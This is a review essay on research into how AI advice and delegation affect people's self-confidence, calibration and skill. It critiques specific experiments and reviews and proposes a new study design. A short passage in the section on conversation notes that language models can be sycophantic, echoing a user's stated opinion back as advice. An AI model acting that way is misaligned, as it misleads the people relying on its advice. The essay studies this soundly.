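In the first experiment, more confident people wrote slightly less complete plans when they had asked for advice. The researchers conclude that advice from generative AI disturbs calibration. But the analysis used the confidence ratings that people gave before seeing the advice for that event, so that advice could have changed only the plans, not the ratings. Confident people relied less on the AI's detailed text, which may be why their plans contained fewer steps.

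When the researchers assigned advice at random, more confident people wrote more complete plans, and advice did not reliably change that relationship. It changed only when people chose whether to take advice, so the change may reflect who asked for help and how they used it.

#### Longer experience with an AI

People who use an AI at work get much more experience with it than two pieces of advice provide. *The Confidence Equation*, from the Journal of Management Studies, is the researchers' own summary of six longitudinal studies in which people used an AI for longer. Participants estimated companies' credit ratings over three sessions, saw an AI's advice each time and could change their answers. They also received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's.

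Participants' first estimates moved closer to the AI's as they gained experience. They became more accurate and relied on the advice more, but still gave extra weight to their own first impressions. When they also saw the previous year's rating, they followed the AI more if its estimate was close to that rating.

The studies describe learning, but the summary reports no ratings of self-confidence. People's first estimates may have changed because they learned how to judge a company's credit, which would give them reason to become more confident in their own ability. But they may have only learned to predict what the AI would say, in which case they would have reason to be more confident in the joint answer but not in themselves. A final session without the AI, with a confidence rating for each estimate, would help to distinguish these explanations.

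### Whether people judge themselves by the AI's output

A common worry is that AI makes people overestimate themselves because they take credit for its work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reports that the participants scored about 3 points higher than a comparison norm but overestimated their scores by about 4 points.

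These figures show that people were overconfident about their joint performance with the AI, but not that AI caused the overconfidence. Despite its title, Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* notes that people tend to overrate themselves anyway. Suppose someone would get 10 problems right alone and guess 14, but gets 13 right with AI and guesses 17. They would overestimate their score by 4 in both cases. Koch's figure caption describes the gap as widening, while the main text says that people "continued" to overestimate. To tell which is right, we would need to compare the overestimate with and without AI.

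Koch reports that the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which the lowest scorers overestimate themselves most, weakened or disappeared when people used AI. One possible reason is that AI gives weaker and stronger performers many of the same answers, so their scores differ less. If so, the pattern could have changed without any change in how well people know themselves.

#### The decoupling argument

Koch uses these results to argue that AI separates things that normally go together. Without AI, a good essay is evidence that its writer understands the subject. With AI, a beginner can produce an expert-looking essay and judge their own ability by it. Koch calls this *metacognitive decoupling* and defines it by three conditions:

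- output improves much more than understanding
- people's self-assessment rises about as much as their output
- calibration gets worse or fails to improve

Koch's paper brings together earlier research and reports no new experiment, so its argument depends on how well those conditions fit the existing evidence.

The first condition has good support in at least one setting. Koch describes a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics. Those with a standard GPT-4 assistant did 48% better during practice than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later test taken without it. A version of the assistant designed to protect learning largely avoided this loss.

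The second condition is the central one, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the randomized event-planning experiment, advice raised the completeness of people's plans by 12 percentage points but did not raise their average self-confidence. In the colour-judgement experiment by Holland and Neyedli, participants' self-confidence stayed level while their accuracy rose and fell with the aid's accuracy. Participants in both experiments do not seem to have judged themselves by the results they achieved with help.

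Koch also cites the income experiment as evidence that a confident AI makes people more confident. That experiment did not compare a confident AI with an unconfident one, though, and some people became less confident. It suggests that people may copy how confident an AI appears, which is different from judging themselves by the quality of their output.

Another study Koch cites, of 301 people, found that longer explanations made them more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch infers that people may also come to overrate their own understanding. But the result concerns only confidence in the AI's answers, and people can be convinced by an explanation without feeling able to produce it themselves.

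The third condition is hard to fail, because it holds whether calibration worsens or stays the same. Koch also expects findings to vary with how people form their confidence, and expects less decoupling among people with expertise or outside feedback. That is plausible, but it means many different findings would fit the model. The best-supported version of the argument is that AI can improve people's results without giving them an accurate idea of how good those results are. There is much less support for the claim that they also come to think more highly of their own ability.

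Koch's suggestion about explanations would be easier to test. If it is correct, explanations that only sound fluent will raise confidence more than they improve calibration, while explanations that point out differences between the person's reasoning and the AI's will improve calibration. Researchers could give people the same advice with each kind of explanation and then ask them to predict their score on an unaided test.

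### Feeling more able by comparison

People can gain confidence from an AI that gives them no help. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, showed people a piece of work and told them that either a generative AI or another survey participant had made it. Everyone in a given comparison saw the same work, such as a poem by Robert Frost, whichever label it carried. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do better.

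| Work shown | Confidence if labelled AI-made | Confidence if labelled human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 |
| Factual paragraph about rain | 3.05 | 3.03 |

People were more confident when they thought an AI had made the creative work, but the label made no difference for the factual paragraph. Reich and Teeny explain this by social comparison. People judge their abilities partly by comparing themselves with others, and participants rated AI as worse than a human at creative work but about equal at writing the factual paragraph.

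In another experiment, people read either a good or a bad cartoon caption, labeled as AI or human. The AI label raised confidence to a similar extent with both captions, and average confidence was 3.61 with the AI label and 3.19 with the human label. The caption's quality had a larger effect, with confidence averaging 4.11 after a bad caption and 2.71 after a good one.

The extra confidence made people somewhat more willing to try. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought an AI had written it agreed to write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. But the confidence did not improve their work. Participants who had seen an "AI" caption rated their own captions as funnier than the other group rated theirs, but three independent judges found no difference in how funny the two groups' captions were.

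These experiments always compared an AI with a human. No group saw unlabeled work or no work at all, so the experiments can't show whether the AI label raised confidence or the human label lowered it. The main measure was whether people thought they could do better than what they had just seen, so a low opinion of the AI would raise the rating even if people's general view of their ability stayed the same. People who saw the AI label also rated their own captions as funnier, which suggests that a low opinion of the AI doesn't fully explain the effect, although this difference was smaller.

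The effect may also fade as people's opinion of AI changes. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. In two further experiments, describing the AI as having more emotional depth or authenticity lowered people's confidence in their own creative ability, just as describing a human that way did. People who come to think AI writes better than they do could lose confidence by comparing themselves with it.

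Someone who reads a language model's draft may gain confidence because the draft helped them, because they think they could have written a better one, or because they have taken on its confident tone. An experiment that gives one group AI advice and another group nothing can't separate these causes. Giving both groups the same advice under different labels would help isolate the effect of comparing oneself with the model.

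### After handing work over

Delegating a task might change people's trust in a system more than their self-confidence. They may learn a lot about the system from the finished result, but little new about how well they could have done the task themselves. When people take advice instead, they can compare their own answers with the AI's.

Li and colleagues assigned a third of their participants to an arrangement close to delegation, in which the AI's answer always stood. Another third made the final decision themselves, and for the rest, the answer came from whichever was more confident, the participant or the AI. People's confidence moved towards the AI's in all three groups, with no reliable difference between the groups. Watching an AI decide may therefore be enough to change someone's self-confidence. But these participants still answered every case before seeing the AI's answer, so the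 arrangement saved them no work and they could compare each result with their own answer.

In Patton's warehouse experiment, the gap between trust and self-confidence did not depend on whether people had first worked with or without the aid. Self-confidence could still have changed, since the gap would stay the same if both ratings rose or fell by the same amount.

#### Handing over the answer while practising

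Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, studied people who could hand over part or all of a task. In an online experiment, 704 people practised fractions and then took a six-question test without AI. A control group practised alone, while the others had a language-model assistant that gave hints by default and a full solution on request.

The study also found no significant differences between the groups in how accurately people judged their own performance, so it gives no sign that access to an assistant made them worse at this.

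However, the researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, not how much people used it. Fewer than 40% of those given the assistant with no further intervention ever asked for a complete answer. Any effect of delegating whole problems could be hard to detect in the group's average, because most people in it never delegated one. Those who asked for complete answers more often also did worse on the test, but they may have been weaker at fractions to begin with.

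People with less self-confidence asked for complete answers more often, whereas trust in AI did not reliably predict these requests. This fits the earlier evidence that self-confidence influences what people delegate. It also makes it hard to tell whether delegating lowers confidence, because the people who delegate most are often those who doubted themselves from the start. If they are still less confident afterwards, delegating may not be the cause.

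Some participants received feedback between problems on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer. It also seemed to improve test results, though the two-sided confidence interval just included no effect. It did not noticeably improve how well people judged their own performance.

#### Confidence in an agent's work

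When an AI agent completes a whole project, people's confidence in the result can differ greatly from their confidence in themselves. After their session, the professionals using GitHub Copilot rated their confidence in the finished work, so their ratings don't show whether working with the agent changed their confidence that they could do the analysis alone. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to delegate a project or do it themselves, then ask both groups how well they expect to do on a similar project without AI. If both groups then did that second project, the results would show whether any change in confidence was justified.

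#### Losing skill without losing confidence

People who delegate a lot may lose practice, but losing skill does not necessarily make them less confident. Maier and colleagues note that students who did worse after practising mathematics with unrestricted AI did not recognise the decline, so their confidence fell less than it should have. They also cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after months of working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths without it. That result does not show whether the endoscopists' confidence changed.

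People can also become more skilled and less confident at the same time. Someone who practises with accurate feedback may improve while learning that they had overestimated themselves. So self-confidence can fall without harm, and stable self-confidence isn't always a good sign.

*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how accurately people judge themselves when they routinely outsource work to AI and rarely evaluate their own performance. These declines could reflect overconfidence or underconfidence, so they do not show whether confidence rose or fell. The fractions experiment found no comparable decline, but its participants used the assistant for only one short practice session, and months of routine delegation could have a different effect.

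## What studies of AI advice have not tested

In most experiments on AI advice, people do one kind of task in a single session and receive a recommendation in every case. At work, people often decide for themselves whether to consult an AI, handle other tasks at the same time, and are accountable for the result. Five reviews roughly indicate how well research covers these conditions, although they span different periods and count different things.

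### Counts from the reviews

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision.

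Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, and people did not choose what to hand over in any of them. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback that it used to assess patients. In another, the AI selected which images to pass to a person. In the third, people edited summaries that the AI had written.

Gomez, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, classified 131 interaction sequences from 105 articles. In 67, the AI's answer appeared with the problem, and in 28 it appeared after the person had answered. Nine included some form of delegation, and in some of those the AI delegated to the person. Raees and Papangelis, in their review of 22 studies, considered only cases in which the person makes the final decision, so their definition of appropriate reliance excludes delegation.

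| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Gomez and colleagues | Raees and Papangelis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | 2020 to mid-2023 | 2013 to mid-2023 | 2018 to 2025 |
| Arrangements other than advice | Under 5% of systems | Delegation in 9 of 131 sequences | Outside the definition |
| Lay participants | Online crowdworkers in 164 of 370 comparisons | 60 of 108 tasks | 20 of 22 studies |
| Simulated AI | 65 of 370 comparisons | 39 of 105 articles | 7 of 22 studies |

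Much of this research predates the wide use of language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) reported an update limited to generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons and found the same pattern. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. People also gained more from AI when they divided the work with it, although the researchers warn that those studies may differ from the others in other ways.

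The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments with generative AI measure how well the AI does alone. Suppose people score 60 without AI and 70 with it. If the AI alone scores 80, they would have done better to delegate everything. If it scores 65, they and the AI did better together than either did alone. More than nine in ten of all the comparisons lack the AI-alone score needed to tell these situations apart. Researchers could get that score at little expense by running the AI on the same cases and scoring its answers in the same way.

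### The choice to ask

Wolczynski and colleagues note that theories of advice-taking assume that advice is always available and that people decide only how much weight to give it. In 14 of the sequences that Gomez and colleagues sorted, people had to request the AI's answer to see it, but they could finish the task without requesting it in only three.

When people can choose whether to see advice, their self-confidence may affect whether they ask for it. Suppose someone asks for advice on 20 of 100 cases and follows it on 15. The AI has influenced at most 15 of their 100 answers, even though their acceptance rate is 75%. Someone who sees advice on all 100 cases and follows it on 40 has a lower acceptance rate, 40%, but relies on the AI more.

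*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* describes the event-planning study in which people could choose whether to ask for the AI's plan. Those with more confidence in the AI and less in themselves were more likely to ask. This fits the rule from the delegation studies, but the experiment did not vary either kind of confidence.

*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) describes people using an interface where they could do each step themselves or ask an assistant. The researchers told one group to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Some people in that group used it on many tasks and others hardly at all, and on average the group delegated only modestly more than people without that instruction. But the group made the fewest clicks and visited the fewest pages, because a single request could replace several steps. Counting requests would therefore understate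 how much work they handed over.

A good test would randomly assign people to advice that is always on screen, advice on request, or no advice, and score all their cases, including those where they never asked for advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* covers part of this. Its three experiments compare advice that is always on screen, advice on request, and advice that appears only when the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

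*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers delegation as well as advice. Participants chose which of three AI advisers, if any, they would consult, let draft a message, or let act for them. Asking the same people about each role can show whether those willing to consult an adviser are also willing to let it act.

### Which self-confidence, and when

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured the accuracy of final decisions, but only 8 measured people's confidence in their decisions. A confidence rating given after the advice covers only the answer the person reached with the AI's help.

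At the end of the event-planning experiments, participants also answered the question "How good do you think you are at planning events?" The question is clearly about ability, but participants answered it only once, so we can't tell from their answers whether working with the AI changed how they saw their own ability.

Researchers could instead ask people, before and after they work with an AI, how many of the next 20 cases they would get right without it. This estimate is less ambiguous than a rating from 1 to 7, and researchers can check it by having people do the cases without the AI. Asking often may change the answers. Researchers could measure this effect by questioning some participants throughout and others only at the start and end.

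### One task, one session, one AI

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how misleading a single task can be. It used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for several tasks:

| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made an AI's decisions worse when the task involved hotel reviews and better when it involved birds, so a study of only one task would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it used. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain the difference, but the experiment did not test it.

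Researchers often choose tasks for which data are easy to get. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that popular public datasets had led many researchers to the same few questions. One is whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, a threshold they call outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Three studies of confidence or delegation used this question (Ma, Shi and colleagues; Li and colleagues; Spitzer and colleagues). Agreement among their results would be weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement across three different tasks.

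In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers gave each participant ten decision tasks, drawn at random from 30 used in an earlier study. Using an existing set kept the researchers from picking tasks that were likely to produce the effect they were looking for. But participants saw each task only once, so they had little chance to learn where the AI was reliable. Studying this learning requires fewer tasks and more cases of each, as in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, whose participants carried beliefs about the AI from one task to the next.

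Most experiments are also short, though they may include many decisions. According to Zhang et al., series of up to 50 cases are common, and people may become complacent as they tire. Someone who consults an AI twice a week has less reason to tire but more time to forget how it performed. The credit-rating studies are an exception because they brought people back for three sessions. Researchers could separate the effects of fatigue from those of experience by giving one group 60 cases in a single sitting and another group the same 60 over six weeks.

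In most studies, the AI stays the same throughout. Some experiments, such as those with chess puzzles and coloured pictures, changed its accuracy partway through, which is easy to do with a simulated AI. But a new version of a language model can be better at one task and worse at another. Researchers could replace the model between sessions and tell only half of the participants, to see whether people notice such changes and how long they keep relying on old impressions.

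### Other work and responsibility for errors

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues recorded features such as the type of task, the type of AI and whether the AI explained its answers, but not whether participants had other work to do or who was responsible for mistakes. Their results therefore can't show how much these last two conditions matter or how often experiments varied them.

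Operators' other tasks are central to research on automation, because operators often delegate one task to attend to another. Having other tasks could make people use advice less or more. Wolczynski and colleagues cite research on clinical software in which large numbers of recommendations led to "alert fatigue", and clinicians accepted fewer of them. In the monitoring studies that Patton reviewed, by contrast, busier people spent less time checking the automation, which makes it easier to miss errors.

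The difference may depend on which response takes less effort. A busy doctor can ignore an alert by doing nothing, but if the software has already filled in a diagnosis, doing nothing means accepting it. Researchers could test this by giving half the participants a second task and, within each half, varying whether the AI's answer is the default.

Being responsible for a decision could also make people rely on AI either more or less. A doctor who has to explain a mistake to a patient may prefer their own diagnosis because they know the reasons for it. Or they may follow the AI because overruling it would be harder to defend. Researchers could test this by telling one group that they will have to justify every answer, a second group that they will have to justify only answers that differ from the AI's, and a third that they won't have to justify any. If people mainly want to avoid blame, the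 second group should follow the AI most, including when it is wrong.

Repeating the experiment with delegation would show whether people hand over fewer cases when they remain responsible for the outcome. The choice in *Hiding Behind Machines* at least affected someone else's payment, but participants had already done the work when they made it.

### Lay participants and low stakes

Lay participants took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but in only 60 of the 108 tasks that Gomez and colleagues counted. Gomez and colleagues also searched a medical database, and healthcare was their largest category, with 26 tasks. The shortage of experts therefore seems worst in studies designed to measure whether people rely on AI in the right cases.

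It is unclear how much this changes the results. The 2024 meta-analysis found no reliable difference between crowdworkers and other participants, but in the 2026 update crowdworkers gained less from AI. The two groups probably also did different tasks, so the gap may have little to do with who they were. A fair comparison would give professionals and laypeople the same cases and the same AI, and would also match the AI's advantage over each group. An AI that is right 75% of the time is a good adviser to someone who scores 60% but a poor one to someone who scores 90%.

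Low stakes may also affect what trust ratings measure. Trust in Lee and See's sense involves vulnerability, and Lai and colleagues cite an argument that researchers can study trust only where something is at risk. An online participant who might lose a few cents is hardly vulnerable, so their rating may just be an estimate of how often the AI is right.

Rewards affect how carefully people treat advice. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people solved logic puzzles with an AI. Participants rejected faulty advice 20% of the time, but 42% of the time in an experiment that offered incentives. Experiments without rewards may therefore overstate overreliance in work where errors have serious consequences, though participants offered incentives still failed to reject most of the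 faulty advice.

Researchers can't ethically test doctors by giving them wrong advice about real patients, but they could mix old cases with known outcomes into a doctor's ordinary work, provided that nobody acts on the decisions about those cases. Such a study should also withhold the outcomes for a while. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see how an investment turns out. Experiments that reveal the right answer after each case may therefore overestimate how quickly people learn when to trust an AI.

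### What simple experiments can show

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* argues that these experiments have to be simple, because people who work with a language model over several turns make many small decisions, and it is hard to tell which ones depended on trust or self-confidence. A single choice between the AI's answer and one's own avoids this problem and, according to the paper, provides a baseline that researchers need before they study more complex interactions.

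That is a good reason to start with simple experiments. If researchers randomly vary one thing and people's choices change, the researchers know the cause. The paper also argues that such choices are common in real software, citing code editors whose suggestions programmers accept or ignore. But that example fits experiments on advice better, because programmers see the suggestion before they choose.

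#### Conversation with a language model

In a conversation, people help produce the advice they receive. The event-planning experiments gave everyone the same prepared plan, so differences in people's skill at writing prompts could not affect the results. But this also meant the experiments could not show whether confident people ask narrower questions, or whether less confident people accept the first reply without following up.

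Language models can also be *sycophantic*, meaning they tend to agree with the user. Someone who states an opinion and then asks for advice may get the same opinion back. A simple experiment can measure how people react to an AI that agrees with them, but not how often their own wording leads the AI to agree.

Pairing participants could keep much of the experimental control. One person talks freely with the model, and a second person with the same problem only reads the conversation. Both see the same advice, so if the first person follows it more or becomes more confident than the second, taking part in the conversation is a likely reason.

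#### Approving an agent's actions

A request to approve an agent's action looks much like a trial in a simple experiment, because the person sees a proposed action and accepts or refuses it. Such an experiment could show whether people read more carefully when a warning says an action cannot be undone.

Experiments in which the AI is often wrong are less informative about how people fall into the habit of approving requests without reading them. In many experiments the AI is wrong in 20% to 50% of cases, which gives people a reason to keep checking. If only one in 200 of an agent's actions deserved a refusal, someone who reviewed 50 requests would have a 22% chance of seeing even one bad action. When researchers make errors more common so that they can measure the response, they remove the long run of safe requests that may lead people to stop reading. To study this habit, they would need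 to follow many people for weeks, or occasionally insert a harmless test request that people ought to refuse.

Such studies matter because people often say they want to keep the role of approving an AI's decisions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people how they would like AI to be involved in nine kinds of task. Many wanted it to do most of the work but leave important decisions or final approval to them. Even for scheduling appointments, where 76.8% of responses included having the AI carry out the task by itself, one person wanted it to ask before confirming anything. These answers show what people prefer, but not how carefully they would read requests for approval after receiving many of them.

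### An experiment on arrangement and self-confidence

One experiment with six groups could fill several of these gaps. It would randomly assign people to practise alone, take advice or delegate, and would separately raise or lower their self-confidence at the start.

1. Everyone does the same 20 cases alone. The researchers tell half of them how their score compares with that of experts and the other half how it compares with that of beginners. Both comparisons are true, and they should change self-confidence without giving either group more practice.
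2. Everyone then works through 100 more cases while also doing a second paid task, so that handing a case over saves useful time. The advice group sees the AI's answer to every case. The delegation group chooses whether to hand over each case before seeing an answer. Both use the same AI and know its overall accuracy.
3. On a random fifth of the cases, people also record their own answer before they see the AI's. In the delegation group, they do this after choosing whether to delegate, and the choice still stands. The researchers can then identify overreliance in both groups without making people do all the work they wanted to avoid.
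4. Finally, everyone predicts how many of 20 new cases they will get right without AI, and then does them.

The last step shows whether any change in self-confidence is justified. These results are invented:

| | Predicted score | Actual score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised alone | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Took advice | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| Delegated | 13 | 10 | 3 |

In this example, taking advice made people more skilled than practising alone did, but raised their confidence even more. Delegating left confidence unchanged, but people learned less because they did fewer cases themselves. A study that measured only confidence would have found a problem with advice but missed the larger one with delegation.

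Varying self-confidence at the start would also test whether self-doubt can be self-fulfilling. People who feel less able may delegate more, get less practice and end up less able. If so, participants whose confidence was lowered by comparing them with experts should do worse on the final test than those compared with beginners, and the difference should be larger in the delegation group than in the group that practised alone.

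Such an experiment would need many participants. Suppose the effect of starting self-confidence on the final score differs by 0.2 standard deviations between the delegation and advice groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the experiment would need about 3,100 people in the four groups that use the AI, roughly ten times the average of 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Detecting a difference of 0.4 would require about 780. If scores on the first 20 cases explained half of the variation in the final scores, about half as many people would be enough.
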